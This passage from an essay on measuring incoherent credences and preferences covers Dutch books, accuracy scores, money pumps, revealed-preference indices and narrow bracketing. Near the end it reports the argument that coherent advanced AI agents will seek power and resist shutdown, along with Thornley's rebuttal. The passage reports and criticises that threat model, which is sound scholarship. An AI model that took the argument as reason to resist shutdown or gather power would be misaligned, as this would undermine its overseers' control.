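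Under the Brier score, moving incoherent credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones improves the score in every possible world. To prove this, treat each set of credences as a point, so that the score is the squared distance to the point for the actual world. Let *c* be the agent's credences, *p* the nearest coherent ones and *w* any possible world. The angle at *p* between the lines to *c* and *w* must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from *p* towards *w* would reach a coherent point nearer to *c*. The squared distance from *c* to *w* is therefore at least the squared distance from *c* to *p* plus the squared distance from *p* to *w*, so moving all the way to *p* improves the score by at least the squared distance from *c* to *p*. Because squared distance is convex, moving only partway also improves the score.

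No other credences can guarantee a larger improvement. Averaged over the worlds using the probabilities in *p*, the score of *p* is the best possible, and it is better than that of *c* by exactly the squared distance between them. Any other credences therefore improve on *c* by no more than this on average, and their guaranteed improvement cannot exceed their average improvement. Measured this way, the degree of incoherence is the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy that the agent misses. For the careless woman it is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the difference between her score of 0.52 and the 0.50 she could have had. The same equality holds for every continuous, additive and strictly proper measure, whether or not it is convex.

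This gives a meaning to every comparison of incoherence, even between agents who are not on the same straight line. To conclude that the less incoherent agent is better off, we also need the principle that forgoing less guaranteed accuracy makes an agent better in at least one respect. An analogy with money gives this principle some support. Someone who turns down a sure extra £90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a sure extra £1, even if the first person might still end up richer.

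The principle is weaker than it may look, because it compares each agent only with the best alternative to her own credences, not with the other agent. The newcomer who was sure of dry weather in a rainy town gives up no guaranteed accuracy. His neighbour, with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.11 in no rain, gives up a little, but most people would prefer her forecasts.

### A coin whose chance of heads the agent knows

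In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek objects that the size of an agent's sure loss is a poor measure of how useful the agent's credences are. He uses an example from Joyce and from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads, as he should, but also 0.2 in tails. An opponent can buy a bet on heads and a bet on tails from him for 0.20 each, and one of them is certain to pay 1. Joshua therefore loses 0.60 on a total stake of 2, an exploitability of 0.3. The coherent credences nearest to his are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails.

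Joshua then has to choose between two options. F is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while G is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Using his credence of 0.2 in heads, he values F at 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 and G at 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6. He therefore chooses G, and since 0.2 is the true chance of heads, 4.6 is also G's actual expected value.

Suppose he first moves to 0.5 and 0.5. He now values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5, so he chooses F. At the coin's true chance, F is worth only 3.8, which is 0.8 less than G, so he has eliminated his sure loss but chosen the worse option. He starts to prefer F less than halfway to 0.5, when his credence in heads passes 1/3.

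Joshua's credence in tails was wrong from the start. If he had used it to make the choice, treating the chance of heads as 0.8, he would have picked F. Konek therefore works out what Joshua would earn by relying on each of the two credences.

| Credences in heads and tails | Exploitability | Expected value using the credence in heads | Expected value using the credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
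| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.30 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If he moves towards the known chances instead, his credence in heads stays the same, and his credence in tails eventually passes 2/3 and supports G too. This path reduces his exploitability exactly as fast as the other one. Konek also shows that someone with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, who is slightly open to a Dutch book, can expect to do at least as well as someone with 0.5 in each, in every choice between two options that depends on this coin.

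Joyce thinks credences of 0.5 and 0.5 beat Joshua's in every world but are not the ones he should adopt, since his evidence points elsewhere. Staffel can agree, because she presents her theory as a way to evaluate thinkers from the outside and says it cannot tell a particular thinker how to change their credences. Jackson finds this a little disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers, who might have hoped for some guidance.

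Staffel's book also has a way to take Joshua's evidence into account. Besides coherence, rationality may require that credences match known chances. What Staffel calls the bundle strategy is to find the credences that satisfy all the requirements together and measure the distance to the nearest of those. For Joshua the only such credences are 0.2 and 0.8, so the strategy measures his progress towards them. Staffel thinks this has significant advantages over scoring each requirement separately and combining the scores, but it needs a full list of requirements before anyone can say which changes bring an agent closer to satisfying them.

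### Scoring credences by the choices they recommend

Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but repairs it by replacing exploitability with what he calls guidance value, which measures how good the choices are that a credence recommends. He builds on work by Schervish, Levinstein and Pettigrew. If an agent's credence *x* in a proposition is above *t*, she will accept an offer to buy, at price *t*, a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true. She forgoes a gain of 1 − *t* if she declines and the proposition is true, and loses *t* if she accepts and it is false.

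If every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her average cost over the offers she might face is (1 − *x*)²/2 when the proposition is true and *x*²/2 when it is false, which is half the Brier score. A different distribution of prices gives a different score, and Konek proves that, under weak assumptions, every score built this way is strictly proper. The same kind of score therefore measures both how accurate credences are and how useful they are for making choices. For any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative does better in every world on both measures.

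This also puts Joshua's loss in proportion. At the true chance, moving to 0.5 raises the expected Brier score of his credence in heads from 0.16 to 0.25, but it lowers that of his credence in tails from 0.52 to 0.25. Averaged over all prices, the move does him good, though it harms him in the choice between F and G. The move towards the known chances does more good. Halfway there, at 0.2 and 0.5, his expected score is 0.41, against 0.545 for 0.35 and 0.35. It offers no guarantee, however. If the coin does land heads, credences of 0.2 and 0.5 score 0.89, which is worse than the 0.68 he started with. (Konek's table prints other scores for these credences in the two outcomes, but the expected scores he gives agree with these.)

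Someone who wants both accuracy and good guidance may have to use two different scores, and a move that is sure to improve one might not improve the other. Konek proves that a single small move towards coherence improves both in every world if the scores are similar enough, in a sense he defines. The Brier score meets this condition when paired with either of two other standard scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, but those two can fail it when paired with each other. For an agent with credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, no small move is sure to improve both the logarithmic and the spherical score.

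Konek does not defend the assumption that an agent's two scores will be similar, and he says it is not obvious how to. His proof covers one proposition and its negation, and his measure covers only choices between two options with two possible outcomes. He also rejects weighting the offers by how much the agent cares about them, since she may never face the choices she cares about most. If the weights instead reflect how likely she is to face each choice, they change with her circumstances, so a move that is sure to help in one setting may not be sure to help in another.

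### Learning from evidence while incoherent

Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that when incoherent agents respond to evidence using Bayes' rule, which was designed for coherent agents, judgements about which of them is closer to coherence can depend on luck. In his example, two agents have opinions about the chance θ that a coin lands tails. Because θ can take any value from 0 to 1, each agent's credences form a curve over that range, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. Agent A's curve, 1/(1 − θ), has infinite area, so A is infinitely far from coherence. Agent B's curve, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), has area π, so B is also incoherent but closer to coherence than A.

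They toss the coin once. Each agent multiplies their curve by the probability of the observed result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. A coherent agent would then rescale the curve so that the area under it was 1 again, but Babic leaves this step out.

| | Area before the toss | Area after tails | Area after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Agent B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

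After tails, B is still more coherent than A, but after heads, A is perfectly coherent and B is not. Both agents responded to the evidence in the same way, and neither controlled the coin, so Babic thinks a sound ranking of their rationality should not have changed. He concludes that graded judgements of coherence can mislead.

Measured by area, neither of Babic's agents ends up further from coherence than before, and only their ranking changes. But his method can make an agent more incoherent than she was before. Suppose she knows that a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and gives each possibility credence 0.6. Each credence is 0.1 from the nearest coherent value. After heads, her unrescaled credences are 0.30 and 0.54, and the distance falls to 0.08. After tails, they are 0.30 and 0.06, and the distance rises to 0.32.

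The natural objection is that the trouble comes from leaving out the rescaling step. Without it, someone who began with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also become incoherent, with 0.25 and 0.05 after tails. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence that a graded theory sets out to study. He adds that some curves, such as A's, cannot be rescaled because their area is infinite, and that statisticians often start with such curves because the evidence can make the area finite.

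He also observes that rescaling changes neither inferences about the coin nor predictions of the next toss. This weakens his case, at least for curves with finite area. If the total never affects what the agent predicts or bets, an opponent has nothing to exploit, and we learn little about the agent from a ranking based on the total. If she does bet at the unrescaled numbers, she has skipped a step she could easily have taken. Babic argues against the accuracy defence of approximate coherence, and says he finds the Dutch book defence compelling.

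In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) assume that less incoherence is better and ask which plans for updating do not add to it. In a weather version of their example, Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in clouds with rain, 0.4 in clouds without rain, 0.9 in clouds and 0.1 in a clear sky. Their credences in the two kinds of cloudy weather add up to only 0.8, less than their 0.9 credence in clouds, so an opponent who stakes at most 1 on each bet can take 0.10 from either of them. If they see clouds, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in rain and Clara plans to have 0.3.

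An opponent who knows these plans can still take only 0.10 from Jane, but can take 0.23 from Clara. De Bona and Staffel call the extra 0.13 Clara's plan incoherence. They recommend plans that have none, a requirement they call tolerant conditionalization. To satisfy it, the agent finds a coherent set of credences as near as possible to her own, where distance is the sum of the changes, and plans to condition those credences on what she learns. Several sets may be equally near, so here any planned credence in rain between 4/9 and 5/9 will do. For a coherent agent, the nearest set is her own, so the requirement reduces to ordinary conditioning.

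An agent who carries out such a plan has coherent credences afterwards, whatever the evidence, so the reversal in Babic's example cannot arise for her. De Bona and Staffel stop short of calling this a requirement. An agent who discovers the mistake behind her incoherence should correct it, even if doing so does not lead to the nearest coherent credences. Joshua, who knows the chance of heads, is in this position.

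They use Schervish and colleagues' measure, which divides the sure loss by the largest stake. They prefer this to dividing by the sum of the stakes because the sum measure reflects only the worst error. On that measure, an agent with credence 0 in a proposition that must be true would get the maximum incoherence score however good or bad her other credences were, so correcting those would show no benefit.

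The forecaster described by Schervish and colleagues, whose credences in three kinds of weather added up to only 0.9, could use Bayes' rule without raising her opponent's best return. This agrees with De Bona and Staffel's remark that if credences in a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to less than 1, and we measure the loss against the opponent's escrow, then rescaling the credences and conditioning adds no incoherence. The same is true of credences that add up to more than 1 if we measure the loss against the agent's escrow.

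The three results are therefore compatible. Babic compares one agent with another, and his agents do not rescale their credences. The forecaster's formula divides one credence by the sum of two, so any scaling error they share cancels out. De Bona and Staffel's agents may have errors that no rescaling would correct, such as a credence in clouds that conflicts with their credences in the two kinds of cloudy weather. Bayes' rule does no harm in the forecaster's case, but it does not always protect agents whose credences conflict in other ways.

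### When one requirement cannot be met

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best, a general warning about approximating ideals. If an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may not improve matters and may make them worse. Suppose a monopolist runs a polluting factory. The ideal includes both free competition and a price on pollution, but if nobody can put a price on pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase output and pollution enough to do more harm than good. DiPaolo has applied the same idea to requirements on belief.

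De Bona and Staffel give an example that fits this pattern, although they do not describe it this way. An agent has credence 0.4 in clouds with rain, 0.4 in clouds without rain, 0.9 in clouds and 0.2 in a clear sky. She must also set a price for a bet on rain that is called off if the sky is clear. An ideal agent would use the ratio formula for conditional credence, which here gives 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9.

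Suppose the opponent may stake up to £90 on each bet. She pays the opponent £81 for a bet that returns £90 if there are clouds, and £8 for one that returns £40 if the sky is clear. She sells the opponent a £90 bet on clouds without rain for £36, and a £90 bet on rain, called off if the sky is clear, for £40. She has paid £89 and received £76, and she loses the £13 difference whatever the weather. If there are clouds, she collects £90 on the first bet and pays out £90 on one of the two she sold. If the sky is clear, she collects £40 on the second bet and refunds the £40 for the bet that was called off.

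If she had broken the ratio formula and used a conditional credence of 0.5, an opponent could have been sure of taking at most £9 from her at these stakes. Her credence of 0.9 in clouds is too high to match her other credences, and applying the ratio formula carries that error into a new price. Obeying the formula would not expose her to a sure loss if her other credences were coherent.

If Joshua cannot change his credence of 0.2 in tails, he faces a problem of second best. He can become coherent only by raising his credence in heads to 0.8. That would remove his sure loss, but both his credences would then be badly wrong. He would choose F over G, and his expected Brier score would rise from 0.68 to 1.04.

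Babic considers using the theory to defend a non-Bayesian way of updating for agents who are already incoherent, but objects that this is in tension with the central idea of approximate coherence, that an imperfect agent does better the closer she comes to the ideal. De Bona and Staffel's result supports that idea only for an agent who moves all her credences together, in proportion, along a straight line towards the nearest coherent set. An agent who corrects one credence at a time, or follows one rule of ideal reasoning while breaking another, may leave that line and is then no longer guaranteed to do better.

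## How much can be taken from an agent whose choices nearly fit a utility function?

An agent with perfectly coherent credences can still be certain to lose money if her preferences run in a circle, like the job applicant who paid the dean $60 to get back her original contract. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. No utility function fits these preferences, because vanilla would need a higher utility than itself. Suppose Jones has a pint of vanilla and would pay $1 to swap it for strawberry. An ice-cream seller offers her that trade, then chocolate for the strawberry, then vanilla for the chocolate. If she accepts all three, she has vanilla again and $1 less.

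### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected that Jones can foresee where the trades lead and refuse them. Like the applicant, she needs to decline only the second trade, since she can predict that she would accept the third and end up with vanilla. She then keeps the strawberry, having paid $1 for a flavour she prefers.

Wlodek Rabinowicz removed this way of avoiding the loss by having the seller repeat any offer she refuses, up to a total of three offers. Jones will accept the last offer whatever she holds. If she has accepted the first trade, accepting the second leads to vanilla and refusing it leads to chocolate, so she accepts. If she refuses the first trade, she will accept the other two offers and end up with chocolate. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to vanilla and refusing it leads to chocolate, each less $1, so she accepts. She makes all three trades and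 loses $1, although she could have kept her vanilla and her money by refusing three times.

This reasoning assumes that Jones would still trust herself to choose well after making a mistake, and she might have no reason to. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson avoids this problem by using the version in which the dean asks the job applicant for a fee at the start. Paying ends the series, so he only has to assume that she trusts herself at points she could reach without a mistake.

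Gustafsson shows that the dean can take more than $1,000,000 from the applicant if each of her preferences would hold even when the post she prefers costs a penny more. The dean can plan a long series of offers in which the full, associate and assistant posts come up in turn, each offer is a penny cheaper than the last, and accepting any offer ends the series. At the final offer, she would pay one penny for the assistant post rather than keep the full professorship. At the offer before that, she would pay two pennies for the associate post rather than one for the assistant post. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so at the first one she pays the whole sum for the post she already has. A loss of $1,000,000 takes 100 million planned offers, though the dean makes only one of them. A less far-sighted applicant, who compared each offer only with the post she held, would do better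 because she would refuse until the assistant post came up at a price she thought worth paying.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended self-regulation, a policy of avoiding, where possible, any option that could lead to an outcome the agent would never choose from the full list. The full professorship less a fee is such an outcome, so the applicant refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers with a money pump in which every option could lead to such an outcome. Suppose a fair draw will assign her one of the three posts. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave the result alone for $10. If she refuses, after the draw he will offer her, for $20, the post she prefers to the one she drew. She would accept that offer whichever post she drew, so refusing now gives her an equal chance of each post at a cost of $20. Paying now gives her the same chances for $10, so she pays, although she could have had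 the same draw for free by refusing both offers.

In Dougherty's own version, Jones starts with a pint of each flavour, and the seller makes the original three offers. Each swap gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. Accepting therefore dominates refusing in each decision, and she doesn't need to reason backwards to see this. Yet if she accepts all three, she has a pint of each flavour again and $1 less. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because if she refuses only the first trade, she keeps her dollar but has two pints of vanilla and no strawberry, which she likes less than the result of accepting all three.

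Dougherty acknowledges that the argument works only if the agent's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. It also requires that her decisions do not influence one another. If refusing the first trade would lead Jones to refuse the others too, her real choice is between making all the trades and making none, and she prefers to make none. An agent who can settle on a single policy for the whole series is therefore safe from this pump.

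### Differences too small to notice

Circular preferences can come from a limited ability to tell things apart. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

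A threshold for money can be costly even without a circle of this kind. Suppose a man with $200 treats any two sums less than a dollar apart as equal and will swap one for the other. An opponent offers him 100 trades in a row, each of which leaves him 99 cents poorer. He accepts them all and ends up with $101, although he would have refused to give up $99 at once. Each choice is within a dollar of what someone who simply wanted more money would choose, so *n* trades cost him less than *n* dollars. But his preferences don't limit *n*, and his small errors add up much as they did for the agent who bought too many lottery tickets.

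He could protect himself by refusing every trade that makes no noticeable difference. This rule requires no memory and stops all the losses, but he would turn down 100 offers of a free 99 cents and miss out on $99. The rule wouldn't help the coffee drinker, who has a definite preference at every step.

A better rule is to remember his starting balance and refuse any trade that would leave him a dollar or more below it. He accepts the first trade, refuses the second because it would put him $1.98 down, and loses 99 cents in all. He has to remember only one number, but if he replaces it with his new balance after each trade, the rule will never stop him. If he resets it every morning, he can lose 99 cents a day, or about $361 a year. A limit on the number of trades gives him cruder protection. With a limit of ten, he can lose up to $9.90.

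This rule makes his choices depend on the past. Had he started with $199.01, he would have accepted the trade he now refuses. The man cannot register small differences directly, but he can detect them indirectly by comparing his options with his starting balance. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, which would make the original $200 irrelevant once it is gone. But Gustafsson allows the coffee drinker a similar method, since she can tell one lump from two because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. Agents with incomplete preferences, who cannot rank some options, can also protect themselves by remembering what they have given up.

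### Measuring the loss from a record of purchases

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much, or more if the other was cheaper. Her purchases fit a utility function if they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out circles of preference like buying A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when A was cheaper.

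*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple example of a violation, which we can put in terms of apples and pears.

| Price of an apple and a pear | Apples and pears bought | Amount paid | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 5 | 4 |

An opponent who knows the shopper's habits can buy each bundle when it is cheap and sell it to her when it is expensive. He needs to start with one apple and two pears in stock, which he replaces at the end. He pays 8 in total and receives 10. She still gets what she wanted at the going price, so her loss is the 2 she could have saved by buying the same bundles in the opposite order.

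Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring how irrational a shopper is by the money such an opponent could extract from her. For each purchase in a circle, they subtract what the next bundle in the circle would have cost from what she paid. Their money pump index is the sum of these differences divided by her total spending in the circle. Here the index is 2/10, or 20%.

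Sidney Afriat had proposed a different measure in 1967. Suppose we count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. As we lower *e*, her purchases reveal fewer preferences, and eventually no violations remain. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest *e* at which none remain, or the limit if there is no highest value. In the example, a budget of 0.8 × 5 = 4 only just covers the other bundle, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. The index is therefore 0.8, which means that she wastes 20% by this measure too.

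The two measures can also disagree sharply, because Afriat's depends only on the step in a circle where the shopper could have saved the smallest share of her spending. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a shopper spends 0.10, 0.10 and 1 on three occasions. On the first two, the next bundle in the circle would have cost exactly what she paid, but on the third it would have cost only 0.01. Reducing her budgets by any amount breaks the circle, so her efficiency is 1, the same as a perfectly rational shopper's. Yet an opponent could extract 0.99 of the 1.20 she spent, or 82.5%.

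Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the supermarket food purchases of 494 households in a large Midwestern city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. Among those 396, the index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 at the average monthly food bill of $213, and only a handful had a median index above 10%. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to have higher index values. Nobody actually traded with the households to extract this money, though experimenters have done so with people whose preferences reverse.

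The 6% is a share of a household's spending within a circle, not of its total spending. The median household had two violating pairs of periods, out of a possible 325. If those two pairs shared no period, they covered 4 of the 26 periods. With equal spending in each period, 6% of the spending in those four would be about 0.9% of the household's total food bill.

Errors in the price data might explain even these losses. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons paid less. They tested whether errors of about that size could have produced the violations, and at the 5% level they could not rule this out for any violation. The test is conservative by design, but even with the assumed error cut to a fifth, it rejected only about 5% of cases. They also simulated households that divided their budgets at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated the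 axiom. Satisfying the axiom is therefore little evidence that a household has a utility function.

With 26 periods, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those of up to four periods. In a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the exact mean or median index is computationally hard to calculate, and therefore impractical for large data sets. The highest value for any single circle is easier to find, and it matters more to an opponent who can choose where to trade. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) reports that this maximum averaged 9.4% across the 396 households and reached 40% for one of them.

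Kader also estimates the mean over circles of every length. The method puts the 26 periods in a random order and extracts 625 circles. These are all 325 pairs of periods and every run of three or more neighbouring periods in that order, closed by a step from the last back to the first. Short circles turn up in more orderings than long ones, so Kader weights the violating circles to correct for this. The estimate converges to the exact mean as the number of random orderings grows. For the 396 households, it averages 6.07%, compared with 6.10% when only circles of up to four periods count.

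Kader concludes that leaving out the longer circles made almost no difference. The evidence for this is limited, because the program stopped after 1,200 orderings for most households. Any particular circle of five periods appears in only about one ordering in 72,000, and a circle of ten periods in one in 113 billion. The sample would probably miss such circles unless a household had very many of them. Kader acknowledges that the method could need an impractical number of orderings if violations occurred only in very long circles, but expects shorter circles to be common in consumer data.

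### Extractable money and wasted utility

An opponent with access to a shopper's whole record can do more than exploit one circle at a time. Lanier and colleagues let the opponent reassign every bundle she bought to any of the dates on which she shopped. The most he can save this way is the total money pump. They prove that it equals the least utility she can have wasted, where utility is the value of the goods to her in money minus the price she pays. (Economists call such utility quasilinear.)

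Suppose the shopper in the example values one apple and two pears at *k* more than two apples and one pear. When she bought the bundle with two pears, she gained *k* in value but paid 1 more than she had to, so she wasted at least 1 − *k*. When she bought the other bundle, she wasted at least 1 + *k*. Her total waste is at least 2, whatever *k* is. It is exactly 2 under some utility function that values the bundles equally, and 2 is also the amount the opponent can extract.

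The same cancellation works for any record. On each date, the shopper could have bought the bundle that the opponent reassigns to that date, so she wasted at least the extra price of the bundle she chose minus its extra value to her. When we add these amounts over all the dates, the values cancel because the opponent only rearranges the bundles she bought. The total is the opponent's profit, so she wasted at least that much.

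Lanier and colleagues show that some utility function reduces the waste to this level. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of matching suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the opponent matches prices to bundles, and each match costs what the bundle costs at those prices. A duality theorem links the cheapest matching to the utility function with the least waste, much as duality linked the most damaging Dutch book to the nearest coherent credences. Linear programming can find this least waste, so the total money pump avoids the computational difficulty of the average index.

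A total money pump of zero is a stricter requirement than having choices that fit a utility function. Suppose someone buys one kilo of rice at 1 per kilo and, after a pay rise, two kilos at 2 per kilo. A utility function fits these choices, since she could not afford two kilos the first time. But buying two kilos at the lower price and one at the higher would have cost 4 instead of 5, so her total money pump is 1. The measure therefore includes money she could have saved only by stocking up earlier, even though she could not afford to.

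Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, an opponent who knows only how often each price and each bundle comes up will, in the long run, make as much per period as one who foresees every purchase. They also consider a shopper who chooses perfectly but works from out-of-date prices. Under their assumptions, the utility function by which her choices waste the least gets closer and closer to her real one as the record grows, despite her mistakes.

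### Sensible choices that combine badly

An agent whose every choice fits the same utility function can still end up with a dominated combination if she applies that function to one decision at a time. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. People choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Many choose the sure gain and the risky loss, because people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

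| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +240 | −760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +250 | −750 |

The second row offers the same chances as the first, with $10 more in each column. This is stochastic dominance, which is weaker than doing better in every case. Because the gambles are independent, a person who takes the risky loss may avoid the loss when the risky gain would have paid nothing, and so come out ahead with the popular combination. If a single draw settled both gambles, so that the $1,000 prize came up exactly when the $1,000 loss did not, the popular combination would always leave the person $10 worse off.

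Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) proves that evaluating decisions separately, which it calls narrow bracketing, can lead people with almost any attitude to risk into a dominated combination of choices. Suppose a woman's utility in each decision is the square root of her winnings. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25 to her, so she takes a sure 26 instead. An even chance of 300 or 400 is worth about 348.2 to her, so she chooses it over a sure 348. Together, these choices give her an even chance of 326 or 426. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of 348 or 448, which is 22 more in each case.

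The two gambles differ only in that one pays 300 more whatever happens. To avoid the risk, she would give up 25 of the smaller gamble's average value but less than 2 of the larger's, an amount economists call the risk premium. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that whenever adding a fixed sum to a gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium, then for any amount up to the size of the change, there is a pair of choices that costs the person that amount. The proof works the same way as the example. The person takes the sure sum where the risk premium is large and keeps the gamble where it is small.

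The exceptions are people whose risk premium stays the same when a fixed sum is added to a gamble. They have constant absolute risk aversion, so their utility function is exponential or, if they are indifferent to risk, linear. They never choose dominated combinations of independent gambles. If the gambles are correlated, however, only narrow bracketers who are indifferent to risk are sure to avoid dominated combinations, because anyone else can overlook how the outcomes combine.

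Rabin and Weizsäcker also relate the possible loss to how far a person's utility function is from this family. They measure the distance as the largest horizontal gap, in money, between the person's utility curve and the best-fitting curve in the family. Some pair of choices costs the person at least that much, or arbitrarily close to it. For most commonly used utility functions, the gap grows without limit as the range of payoffs widens, though people may be less likely to decide separately when the sums are very large. Because the result gives only a minimum for the worst possible loss, it offers no counterpart to the guarantee that nearly coherent credences have low exploitability.

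An agent who partly considers her decisions together can still choose a dominated combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker describe an agent who gives almost all the weight to her combined winnings and only a little to the winnings from each decision on its own. Unless her utility function belongs to the exceptional family, there is some pair of decisions for which she chooses a dominated combination. Their proof does not quantify the resulting loss.

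In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 73% of participants chose the dominated combination with large hypothetical stakes, and 60% did so with small real ones. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated it with 190 people in London and surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Some participants faced two separate decisions, while others saw the four combinations with the totals worked out.

| Share choosing the dominated combination | Two separate decisions | Four combinations |
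|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | not tested |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% | 6% |

With real stakes, the mistake cost only £0.10. In three other pairs of hypothetical decisions in the survey, choosing the dominated combination meant giving up $50 or $75 on average, and between 40% and 50% of people still chose it. For one of these pairs, 29% chose it even when they could see the totals, which Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain. From the survey, they estimated that people made about 89% of decisions narrowly, although their model assumes that everyone has the same utility function. They found no significant effect of education on the rate of dominated choices.

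Showing people the totals removed most of the mistakes in the original problem, but the totals become harder to work out as decisions accumulate. Two decisions with two options each have four combinations, while 20 such decisions have more than a million. A bounded agent therefore has to bracket narrowly to some extent, and can only choose which decisions to consider together.

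## Must an agent be close to the ideal to avoid dominated strategies?

Circular preferences cost Jones a dollar, and judging decisions one at a time leads many people into dominated combinations. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have often argued that an agent capable enough to avoid dominated strategies must behave as an expected-utility maximiser would. If they are right, only ideal behaviour fully protects an agent from dominated strategies, and we can infer a good deal about how an agent chooses from knowing that it is safe from sure losses.

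### The coherence argument

In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system's preferences must fit a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital. He argues that an artificial intelligence has a reason to care about expected utility beyond its popularity in textbooks, because a large family of "coherence theorems" all lead to it.

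The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posted *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) under the name EJT, sets out the reasoning like this:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected-utility maximisation.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of such agents will fit expected-utility maximisation.

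People who accept the conclusion often infer from it that these agents will seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down. Thornley objects that the first premise is false, because none of the theorems usually cited states it.

### What the theorems assume

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms: transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity. The first two together form the ordering axiom. Completeness requires that for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation only if they satisfy all four axioms. Savage's theorem is similar, but it derives the agent's credences from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Neither theorem is about losses. De Finetti's is, but it restricts only credences, and an agent with coherent credences can have any preferences.

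The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies for acting on observations. Such a policy is dominated if an alternative does better in some circumstances and worse in none. By this theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility, using credences that give every possible circumstance a positive probability.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella could wear a raincoat instead, which is worth 2 to her if it rains and 8.5 if it stays dry. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 and 8, and leaving it at home is worth 0 and 10, so neither dominates the raincoat. But tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 3 on average if it rains and 9 if it stays dry, which beats the raincoat either way. The raincoat is also never the best choice, whatever her credence in rain. This example assumes from the start that she has a utility for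 every outcome. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs them.

Money-pump arguments could fill the gap if breaking any one of the axioms led to a sure loss, but nobody has found such an argument for continuity. Suppose an agent always picks the gamble with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only to break ties. She would pay a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and the same dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. No finite utilities fit these choices. But paying is not a sure loss, because she might have died otherwise. *Money-Pump Arguments* reports that an agent of this kind satisfies the other three axioms and that no money pump can force a sure loss on her.

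### Holidays that a traveller cannot rank

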